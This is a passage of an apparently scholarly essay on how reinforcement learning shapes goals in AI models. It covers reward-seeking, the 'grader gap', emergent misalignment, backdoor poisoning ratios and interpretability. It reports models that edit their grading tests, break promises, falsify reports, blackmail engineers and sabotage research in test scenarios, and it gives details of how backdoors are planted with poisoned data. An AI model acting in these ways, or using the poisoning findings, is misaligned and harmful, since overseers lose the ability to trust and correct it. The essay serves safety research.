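0.2 × 15 × [1 + 0.1 × (N − 1)]

| Types of task | Final reward-seeking, starting at 1% | Final reward-seeking, starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 2% |
| 5 | 40% | 6% |
| 10 | 75% | 23% |
| 20 | 98% | 86% |

More varied training makes reward-seeking more common. If reward-seeking starts at a lower probability, training only needs more variety to produce it. *Physics of RL* uses more complicated equations, in which skills change continuously, and finds the same trade-off. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between runs that end in reward-seeking and runs that do not is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold cut in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

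The prediction assumes that reward-seeking earns more on average and that it transfers at least as well as direct skill. When the tasks in the simulations differed in difficulty and similarity, variety still favoured reward-seeking as long as both assumptions held, but either could be false. One reader of the essay objected that a model has to do the task anyway to score well, so training might favour a model that skips the extra reasoning about the grader. Another suggested that drives specific to one kind of task might make the best strategies for it easier to find.

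The essay calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic. It adds up transfers as if they never interfered with one another, and it treats improvement at the task as useless to a model that also thinks about the grader. Correcting the second assumption would probably make reward-seeking easier to learn.

*Physics of RL* also outlines a test but does not carry it out. Researchers would build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait, and set the skill gap and the starting rate of reward-seeking themselves. They would first train on one type of task at a time to check whether reward-seeking grew faster with larger gaps and how far it spread to other tasks. They would then train on several types together to see whether reward-seeking could take over from a lower starting rate. Højmark and colleagues measured an increase in reward-seeking during the training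 of OpenAI's o3, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model. This existing evidence is harder to interpret because nobody has measured the skill gaps or transfers in either case, so the toy model could fit both findings.

### Measuring what training favours

Another approach is to measure the traits of a model's answers while it trains. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* arrives at the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next as the covariance between the trait and relative reproductive success. For a language model, answers replace organisms, and advantage replaces reproductive success.

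In the first section's example of four answers, the two right answers have an advantage of +1 and the two wrong ones −1. If only the right answers are polite, the covariance between politeness and advantage is 0.5, so politeness spreads. If one right answer and one wrong answer are polite, the covariance is 0 and politeness tends not to change. In language models trained by GRPO, estimates from the paper's version of the equation closely tracked the measured changes in traits. Training can therefore spread an unrewarded trait in real language models as well as in a toy one.

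This is a useful way to find out why a trait is spreading, but it can predict only the near term. The covariance is calculated from the answers a model gives at one point in training, and later answers will be different. Once every answer is polite, for instance, the covariance is 0, whatever it was before. Biologists have the same difficulty with the Price equation, which cannot predict a population's evolution over many generations without further assumptions about how the covariance will change.

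Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to give researchers a common way to test arguments that they have so far mostly made in words, and to help developers address the causes of harmful traits. Like the earlier toy model, it predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking, even if total computing power stays the same. This may be because, as in the toy model, spreading the same computing power over more types of task leaves less practice for each specialised skill, while a general strategy gets practice on all of them.

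Van der Weij and colleagues verified the framework in experiments on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models, so it is better supported than the toy model, whose quantities nobody has yet measured. But explaining a change in a trait by measuring the pressures on it is easier than predicting the change from a description of the training pipeline, because the pressures shift as the model learns.

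### Predicting the preferences of maze agents

Brown and Young have come closest to making that kind of forecast, using the small maze agents whose preferences the previous section described. Each agent sees an image of an 8-by-8 maze. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object, which ends the episode, and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. The goal is a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue, which gives 12 possible goals.

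Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then trained separate copies of every agent for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red or black goals. This produced 108 agents, 12 trained in one stage and 96 in two. They also added pipelines in which some mazes held a distractor, an object that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298 agents. They placed every agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. Some of the objects in these 276 test environments had a colour or shape that had never been a goal.

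The 90% accuracy of fitted scores mentioned earlier (89.73% before rounding) came from the 108 agents without distractors. Because those scores were fitted to each agent's own choices, the figure does not show that anyone could have predicted an agent's preferences from its training.

The preferences were still clearly related to training. Agents generally paid more attention to shape than to colour, and crosses had the strongest influence. Training on one feature sometimes changed how much an agent valued another. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, so agents did not simply pursue their most recent goal. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

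Brown and Young's method for predicting preferences, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, one for each of four colours and six shapes. The value v of an object depends on the numbers for its colour and shape. The method then simulates training with an imaginary agent that either reaches the goal, with probability p = σ(v), or reaches nothing. It repeatedly adjusts the ten numbers to increase

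J = p + τ·h(p)

The function h(p) is the entropy, which is largest when the agent is equally likely to succeed or fail. It stops the simulated agent from becoming certain to reach the goal, and the constant τ determines how strongly. J is highest when v = 1/τ, so a full stage of training brings the value of the goal to 1/τ. Brown and Young derived a formula for the result:

new w = w + [(1/τ − φ·Sw) / |Sᵀφ|²] · Sᵀφ

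w is the list of ten numbers, and φ is a list with a 1 for each feature the goal has and a 0 for the rest. The saliency matrix, S, is a table that sets how quickly the agent learns about each feature and how much it confuses one with another. φ·Sw is the goal's current value. In effect, the formula takes the amount by which this value falls short of 1/τ and divides it among the goal's features.

In the simplest case, S is the identity matrix, so the agent learns equally quickly about all features and never confuses them. If τ is 0.5, each stage brings the value of its goal to 2, so the agent reaches the goal 88% of the time when nothing else is available. If every number starts at 0 and the agent trains first on a red diamond, training splits the 2 equally between red and diamond. When the agent moves on to a red cross, that goal already has a value of 1 because it is red, and training splits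 the remaining 1 equally between red and cross.

| Stage | Red | Diamond | Cross | Value of red diamond | Value of red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| After training on red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The idealised agent still prefers its first goal, the red diamond, even though its latest training was entirely on the second, the red cross. Training on the cross increased the value of red, which also raised the value of the diamond. When the agent reaches one of the two objects, that object is the diamond 62% of the time. Reversing the order of training reverses the preference.

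The arithmetic also explains why the agent learns less about the new feature. If the first goal had been a black diamond, red would have started the second stage at 0 and cross would have reached 1 instead of 0.5. Brown and Young note a strong resemblance to the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning, which predicts the same effect, called blocking. An animal that already expects food when a light comes on learns little about a sound that experimenters later add to the light.

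The result also depends on salience. If the entry for cross in S is 2 instead of 1, an agent trained on the red diamond first ends with values of 2.2 for the diamond and 2.0 for the cross, so its preference for the first goal is much weaker. If the cross comes first, it ends at 2.8 and the diamond at 2.0. A first goal with an eye-catching shape is therefore harder to displace. This prediction would be difficult to derive from any of the verbal accounts.

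To apply the method to real agents, Brown and Young had to estimate 57 constants shared by all 298 agents: 55 entries in S, plus τ and the common starting value of the ten numbers. They tested the method by withholding a quarter of the training pipelines at a time and predicting the resulting preferences. They also ran two harder tests. In one, they estimated the constants only from agents with one stage of training and predicted the preferences of agents with two. In the other, they used agents trained without distractors to predict the preferences of agents trained with them. The method succeeded in both, and in every comparison its predicted probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies than those of any rival method they tried.

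One rival method used only the last stage of training and did clearly worse, so the earlier stage matters. Another used both goals but not their order, and came close to matching the full method. In the worked example, leaving out the order would change the predicted chance of choosing the diamond from 62% to 50%, which is not a large difference. Brown and Young accept that order explains only a fairly small part of the variation and that their equations may not yet fully capture its effects.

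They list other limits. All the agents had the same type of network and were trained with the same algorithm, in the same kind of maze, in at most two stages. They trained only one agent on each pipeline, although the many similar pipelines partly make up for this. The method assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' contributions, which suits coloured shapes but may not suit more complicated goals. The preference for shape over colour may not hold elsewhere, since the maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained usually followed colour. The constants in S would probably need re-estimating for a different environment.

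### The accounts and the four tests

Of the standards set out in the first section, the maze study meets measurement most easily, because Brown and Young could record which object an agent reached. The frameworks based on traits also use measurable quantities, if researchers can recognise the trait in a model's answers. The toy model of reward-seeking depends on a skill gap, which researchers could measure if they could reliably tell when a model was thinking about the grader. The hidden motives that Geodesic describes are harder to measure, because different motives can produce identical behaviour throughout training. Betley quotes a workable definition, in which a cognitive pattern's influence is how much the system's actions would change without it. Applying this definition requires a list of the patterns inside a network, which the verbal accounts do not supply.

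*Physics of RL* does well on the requirement to predict results in advance, since it states what should happen in experiments its author had not run. The maze study is weaker here than its results suggest, because Brown and Young had already examined the agents' preferences when they designed the method, and they included the saliency matrix partly to reproduce effects they had seen. Predicting withheld pipelines does test the 57 constants, but it is more like leaving out one drug at a time than like the frozen heart model. A stricter test would fix both the equations and the constants before anyone trained the agents.

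All the accounts have implications for interventions, but most give only the direction of an effect, not its size. For example, shard theory implies that changing the contexts in which a model earns reward will change its drives, and persona selection implies that changing the characters in the pretraining text will change the assistant. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, uses the toy model to separate changes to what a system does from changes to why it does it, and warns against overconfidence in predicting the effects of interventions on motivations. The maze study is more exact. Each training pipeline is an intervention, because the researchers chose the goals, their order and the distractors, and the method predicts how often the agent will choose each object.

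However, its explanation is only partly mechanistic. The equations derive preferences from a simulated learning process, but the ten numbers are not known to correspond to anything in the network, and the constants that describe its biases come from the agents' behaviour. Similarly, the operational model in pharmacology can predict how a tissue responds without identifying the chain of reactions inside the cell. Singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how networks learn, may connect more closely to the weights.

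The maze study also has the clearest scope, but that scope is very narrow. Shard theory and persona selection apply to far more systems, but the cases where they should fail are unspecified. Researchers now plan to extend the maze method to language models, which would require a replacement for the list of colours and shapes. A language model can pursue outcomes as different as finishing a program, pleasing a user or avoiding shutdown, and there is no agreed list of the features that make one such outcome similar to another.

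## Whether training has measurable dose-response relations

Pharmacologists drew dose-response curves for decades before anyone isolated a receptor. AI researchers can likewise vary one feature of training, measure how the model's behaviour changes, and look for a regular curve without first agreeing on how goals form. Several teams have run roughly this kind of experiment on language models and found large effects and a few curves, but the curves can change shape when something else in the training data changes.

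### Candidates for dose and response

A drug's dose is an amount of one substance. In training, the dose could be the number of examples of a given kind, their share of the data, or the number of training steps. An experimenter cannot vary all of these separately. Adding 1,000 examples to a data set makes it larger and lengthens training, while replacing 1,000 existing examples with them removes data that may have mattered. The content of the examples also matters and has no natural scale.

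The response should be a change in a learned goal, but researchers usually measure how often a model does something on a particular test. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many alignment tests, covering deception, cheating, flattery and other problems. The average rank correlation between tests was only about 0.11, where 1 would mean that two tests always put the models in the same order. A single common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, more than chance would produce. The tests therefore have something in common, but a dose-response curve could look quite different depending on which test is used.

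### The grader gap

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because it can look the same in training as trying to do what developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

The researchers had a language model write thousands of fake articles, memos and training manuals about an invented situation. In one version, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer longer for-loops. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy trained on roughly 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about users. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what users prefer. They never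 showed an AI acting on those preferences, because the model might then have just imitated the behavior.

Both copies then wrote code, and the team counted how often each used a feature f, such as comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues call the difference the grader gap:

grader gap = R(grader prefers f, other party prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, other party prefers f)

R is the share of answers that contain f. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap in R is 60 percentage points. The gap would be negative for a model that followed the other party and near zero for one that followed neither.

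Højmark and colleagues added the opposing party because early trials, in which the documents described only one party's wishes, had a problem. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European Union law favoured comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and switched to comprehensions. They also avoided stating the grader's wishes in the prompt, since a capable model might recognise a test and do whatever it thought the testers wanted.

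They applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) from a reinforcement learning run of o3 aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. For each checkpoint they trained 36 copies, covering three matters of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap grew between the early and late checkpoints in every pairing that included the grader. It changed comparatively little in the other pairings, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any authority the documents described. But only two of the four main tests showed a clear and nearly steady rise, and the other two gave mixed results.

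Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) | Gap (log-odds) |
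|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The last column is calculated here from the rounded percentages. It uses the scale that Højmark and colleagues prefer for comparisons, because a percentage already near 0 or 100 can't move much further in that direction. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

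The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing did not make it more dishonest. Most of the gap arose because the opposite belief nearly eliminated its dishonesty. The early checkpoint became more honest with either set of documents, perhaps because both discussed honesty at length.

This dose-response relation has a well-defined response but a crude dose, which is progress through a single training run, measured at four points. A model's skill and its awareness of its own situation can also grow during such a run, and either might affect the gap. Højmark and colleagues examined several rival explanations, including the possibility that later checkpoints absorb documents better, and found none that accounted for the results. They acknowledge that other runs could differ, and vigji's failure to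 find a similar effect in Olmo 3 suggests that some do.

### Checking the gap on known cases

To test the measurement, Højmark and colleagues trained three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap correctly indicated which party each organism had been trained to please. On the other three tests, the organism trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, as the original model had. Separate checks showed that this organism had learned its role least well. Training did, however, move its gap towards users. This suggests that a change in the gap is more trustworthy than its absolute size, which may also reflect accidental differences between the documents about each party.

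Redwood Research supplied two models for a more independent check. It had trained them by reinforcement learning on programming tasks until they learned to edit the tests that graded them. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. In the version based on gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the version based on Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. Redwood had separately reported that the gpt-oss-120b version responded more strongly to the training. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning one way to cheat seems to have made the models more sensitive to graders in general.

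This comparison covers only two doses of hacking training, none and the full amount. Two points cannot show whether the gap rises steadily with each rewarded hack or stays flat and then jumps when the model learns a general strategy. These patterns would call for different precautions.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour in many unrelated situations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of similar requests. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans and advice to hire a hitman. The original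 model gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned behaviour was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models, so the response depends on the model. The researchers describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal. The experiment is therefore evidence about how far the effects of training spread, and only indirectly about learned goals.

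Control experiments by Betley and colleagues show why the number of examples is a poor measure of dose. Training on the same insecure code, with the same number of examples, did not produce similar misalignment when the user in each example explicitly asked for insecure code, say for teaching purposes. They suggest that the difference came from the assistant's apparent intent, which has no unit of measurement.

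The choice of test also affected the response. In another experiment, GPT-4o fine-tuned on number sequences from a model instructed to be evil gave the most misaligned answers when the test questions had the same format as the training data.

Betley and colleagues obtained a curve over training time by testing an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, every 10 steps. For about 40 steps, the probability of choosing a misaligned answer changed in much the same way whether the training code was secure or insecure. After that, it kept rising with insecure code but levelled off or fell with secure code. Skill at the coding task had begun to diverge earlier. They concluded that stopping training early was unlikely to solve the problem.

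Wang and others found that misalignment emerged only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. If that threshold held generally, mixing in plenty of good data would reliably protect against misalignment.

### A poison that works only when diluted

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which good data had the opposite effect. They studied backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a certain cue, called the trigger. They instructed a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words, but earlier research had shown that such data can still pass a trait to another copy of the same model.

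A fresh copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these "poisoned" lists never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, it gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone produced no German answers, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German answers.

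With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the German rate rose from 0% with no poisoned lists to 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, then fell back to 0% when all were poisoned. Drug responses usually rise with dose and level off, so this curve would be unusual in pharmacology.

The proposed explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the number task with the name Michael, so training has no way to tell which of them goes with German. The task takes up much more of each example than the name does, so the network links German to the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the task without German, which leaves the name as the only remaining cue. Clarke and colleagues point out the similarity to the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning, which Brown and Young's maze agents also resembled. They express the idea in an equation:

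L = 1 / (1 + c/np + c/(a + q·nc))

L is the fraction of the trait that the model displays when the trigger is present. np and nc are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean ones match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500), perfectly matched clean data and 30,000 examples in all, the equation gives these results:

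| Poisoned share | Predicted L | Measured German rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 64% | |
| 30% | 81% | 58.7% (peak) |
| 50% | 83% | |
| 90% | 65% | |
| 100% | 3% | 0% |

The equation reproduces the rise and fall, but it places the peak near 50% for well-matched data, whereas the measured peak was at 30%. The measured peak's position varied when the team repeated the experiment. More seriously, without clean data the equation limits L to a/(a + c), or about 3%, however much poison there is. Another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, reached 74% in one run with 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that their equation, which they treat as a simplified hypothesis, cannot explain this result.

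The effect also appears outside German. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, adding clean images raised the success of a backdoor from 9.8% to 60.5%. A more worrying version used examples of reward hacking, each with an instruction that the only aim was to pass the grading script. Developers sometimes add such instructions so that a model associates the bad behaviour with the instruction and behaves well without it. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers under that instruction 6.7% of the time, up from 4.3% before training. When the examples made up 20% of the data and the rest were the model's own honest answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction it stayed at 4.5%. The increase is modest, and each figure is an average of the highest rates reached during training, but anyone who tested the suspicious data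 alone would have missed most of the effect.

### Count or share

Researchers disagree about which quantity to treat as the dose. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors during pretraining in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for every size of model, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In those experiments, the effect depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

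*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports the opposite for a different attack, in which 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000. In the same research, poisoning could make a model fonder of Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan, but not fonder of Reagan when a prompt mentioned Catholicism. In the German experiments, neither the number nor the share of poisoned lists was sufficient. The model needed about 500 poisoned lists even with 100,000 clean ones, and the same share could produce a high German rate in a large data set and no German in a small one.

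Pharmacologists used theory to decide which measure of dose to plot. In Hill's equation, binding depends on the concentration of drug around the receptor, so they plot concentration and can treat the total amount swallowed as a rough guide to it. AI researchers have no equivalent theory of which property of a data set determines what the model learns, so they may have been plotting only a rough guide to that property.

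### Indirect training can work better than direct training

The kind of training can also matter more than the amount when developers try to improve behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional scenarios, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to reach its goal. The table shows how often it did so after training on different data.

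| Training data | Tokens (words or word fragments) | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, in a larger data set | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last row, the AI was helping a person who faced a dilemma, in an ordinary conversation, rather than facing one itself. This data matched the best direct training with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens. That ratio comes from a single level of response, so it doesn't establish that the advice is 28 times as potent. Pharmacologists use potency ratios when two drugs have curves of the same shape, because the ratio is then the same at every level.

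The quality of the answers affected the rate of harmful actions much more than their quantity did. Claude made the advice data by drafting each answer and then rewriting it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. The rate of harmful actions was 1% with the rewriting and 19% without it.

Direct training also made the test less informative. It lowered the rate of harmful actions in scenarios like those in the training data, but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit. The model trained on advice did best in the audit's overall category for misaligned behaviour. A steep dose-response curve on a test that resembles the training data may therefore show only that the model has learned to pass that test. Kutasov and colleagues say they lack complete mechanistic explanations for several of their findings, which limits their ability to predict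 how the techniques will work in new settings.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Training on a large collection reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Larger collections tended to do better. This is the closest result to a dose-response curve in this work, although the smaller collections also differed somewhat in content.

Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with conversations in which the reward favoured traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model scored higher than one trained for just as long on the usual data on 44 of 53 independent tests, and significantly lower on three. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. When the replacement conversations were only about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests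 on other subjects. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from about 14% to 40%.

A control model trained on the same conversations, but rewarded for general helpfulness, did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas a model rewarded for the beneficial traits improved on seven. The reward, rather than the conversations, must therefore have caused the improvement. But the experiment compared only doses of 0% and 5%, so it doesn't show whether 1% would have been enough or 20% would have done harm.

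Earlier training may also change how a model responds to a later dose. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, then gave them a general test of misalignment scored from 0 to 1. The score fell by 0.08 in a model that had earlier been trained for beneficial traits with reinforcement learning, and by 0.36 in a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The smaller drop might therefore come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the beneficial traits.

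### What an unexplained curve can support

Narrow training had broad effects in the experiments on insecure code and health conversations, but much narrower effects when Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude directly on dilemmas. Knowing the amount of training would not have been enough to predict this difference. One possible reason, which the persona selection account would suggest, is that some examples imply more than others about the assistant's character. Nobody can yet measure how much a set of examples implies before training on it.

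These studies establish causes because researchers chose what to add to the data. They show, for example, that clean lists made the German backdoor appear. But the curve relating the amount of training to the size of the response is still a correlation. It describes how the two varied together in one model, with one mixture of data and one test, and does not identify what the training acted on. It has no term corresponding to the number of receptors in pharmacology's operational model.

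The German experiment shows how a dose-response curve can mislead. Suppose a safety team had tested only poisoned lists and increased their number from 5,000 to 100,000. The response would have stayed between 0% and 4%, and the team might have declared the data harmless at any dose. Its measurements would have been correct, but its conclusion would have failed as soon as another team mixed in clean lists, because the response depended on the contrast between the two kinds of data, which the first team never varied.

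Dose-response curves can still be useful when conditions stay the same, just as lithium levels are useful in treating bipolar disorder. Højmark and colleagues suggest tracking the grader gap during a training run, since a sudden rise might be an early sign that the grader is rewarding something the developers did not intend. A low gap would be less informative, because the researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively to get reliable results. With a new model, a gap near zero could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

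Dose experiments can also rule out theories. If each poisoned example added a fixed amount to a trait, the German rate could not have fallen to zero as the poisoned share rose to 100%. If only the code in the examples mattered, a user's request for insecure code could not have prevented emergent misalignment. If the text of the conversations alone produced the benefits that Jagadeesh and colleagues found, changing the reward would not have removed them. A successful model of goal formation would have to account for all of these results and predict the shape of a dose-response curve that nobody has yet measured.

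## Whether goals can be found inside a trained network

Dose-response experiments vary the training data and record how the finished model behaves, without examining what happens in between. Anyone who has a model's weights can read every number it computes, whereas pharmacologists have never been able to measure a living cell so completely. Interpretability research uses this access to the model to explain its behaviour by its internal workings, so it might find what links training data to learned goals, as a receptor links a drug to its effect.

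Researchers can find goals inside a trained network only if those goals correspond to identifiable structures, rather than being summaries of many separate habits, and if the available tools can recover those structures. The evidence on both points is strongest for small game-playing agents and is harder to interpret in large language models.

### Tools for examining a network

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A language model has such a list, or vector, for every word fragment. A probe reads one piece of information from this vector. For activations x, a linear probe computes

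P = σ(w·x + b)

where σ is the logistic function and w and b are learned constants. To detect deception, for example, researchers adjust w and b until P is high for known cases of deception and low for honest ones. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that this simple technique had won him over because it works. A successful probe establishes that the information is present, but the network may not use it. The probe may also have picked up something that merely accompanied deception in the examples, such as a topic.

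A probe can find only what its makers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is the direction that represents a feature, each f measures how active that feature is, and b is a constant vector. Training penalises both the error in rebuilding x and the total of the f's, so most features stay at zero for any given input. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The name is a guess, since those texts may have something else in common. The sum also always leaves part of x unexplained.

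Circuit tracing follows how features or neurons influence one another, from the input to the answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced a Claude model's response to a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which promoted the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". However, the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each trace also explains only one response to one prompt, so it cannot establish that a model has a goal, which is a tendency across many situations.

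Steering directly tests whether a direction in a model's activations affects its behavior. Researchers add a multiple of a direction v to the activations while the model runs, so that x becomes x + αv, and see what changes. In 2024 Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models. When a user asked the altered model how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The feature clearly affects what the model writes, but the unaltered model was not preoccupied with the bridge, so steering can create a goal-like tendency as well as reveal one.

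The effect of a direction can also depend on how strongly researchers apply it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model on a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steered one task but, when added together, steered an unrelated one. Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so they may be unusual, but they still undermine the common assumption that a direction stands for one concept and its length only for the concept's intensity.

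### Moving the target of a maze agent

An early success involved one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in the upper right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, this agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in a middle layer that outputs 32,768 numbers, divided into 128 channels. Each channel is a small grid that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze, and eleven of them tracked the position of the cheese.

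The team then edited the activations by hand. Raising a single activation in one channel, at a point corresponding to another part of the maze, often drew the agent there, although that part had no cheese. In another experiment, they recorded the layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze and subtracted the difference while the agent was running. The agent then largely behaved as if the cheese were absent.

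This is good evidence that a learned goal can have a basis inside the network that can be found and edited. The agent still navigated skillfully when its destination changed, which would be surprising if its route were just a set of fixed habits. But control was partial and worked less well for some places than for others. The information about the cheese was also spread redundantly over several channels, and the tendency to head for the corner did not depend on them. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context, much as shard theory would predict. Finding only the cheese channels would therefore have given an incomplete account of what the agent was going to do.

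### Plans inside game-playing agents

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can never pull them back, so a careless push may make the level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, with no planning program built in. The team trained probes to read from the network's activations the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, these readings formed a route, which the network extended and revised over several rounds of internal computation before acting. When the team added the probes' vectors to the activations at chosen squares to suggest a different route, the agent usually took it.

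*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) examined Leela Chess Zero in positions with a single best line of play. A probe could identify the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. When the researchers disturbed the activations at the square where that later move would land, the network became unusually bad at choosing its immediate move, so it was using the information.

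Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied a more open-ended task in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*. Their agents had to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators in a world of 96 by 96 squares, while seeing only a 9-by-11 window. The agents first explored in widening loops and later returned directly to places where they had found food. The researchers trained a decoder on the first three quarters of each episode to predict an agent's past and future positions from the 512 numbers in its memory, then tested it on the last quarter. They describe the agents as planning implicitly.

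The evidence for this is weaker than in Sokoban. The future position of an animal or agent that follows regular paths is predictable whether or not it plans, so the team compared the decoder with a simple baseline. In some experiments they had also trained the agent to report its own position, which makes it less surprising that they could read position from its memory. Their analysis of the agent's choices is more informative about goals. About 50 steps before an agent ate, its past experience of the available patches helped predict which one it would pick. It preferred patches where it had eaten less often, and was indifferent to how close they were to water.

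The Sokoban probes recover a planned route, but the route doesn't identify the agent's goal. Every level has the same aim, so the network never needed to record that aim separately from its methods for achieving it. Someone could read the whole plan and still not know what the agent would do if a level rewarded keeping boxes off the marked squares. The maze experiment is more informative about goals because the agent's destination varied.

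### Features behind emergent misalignment

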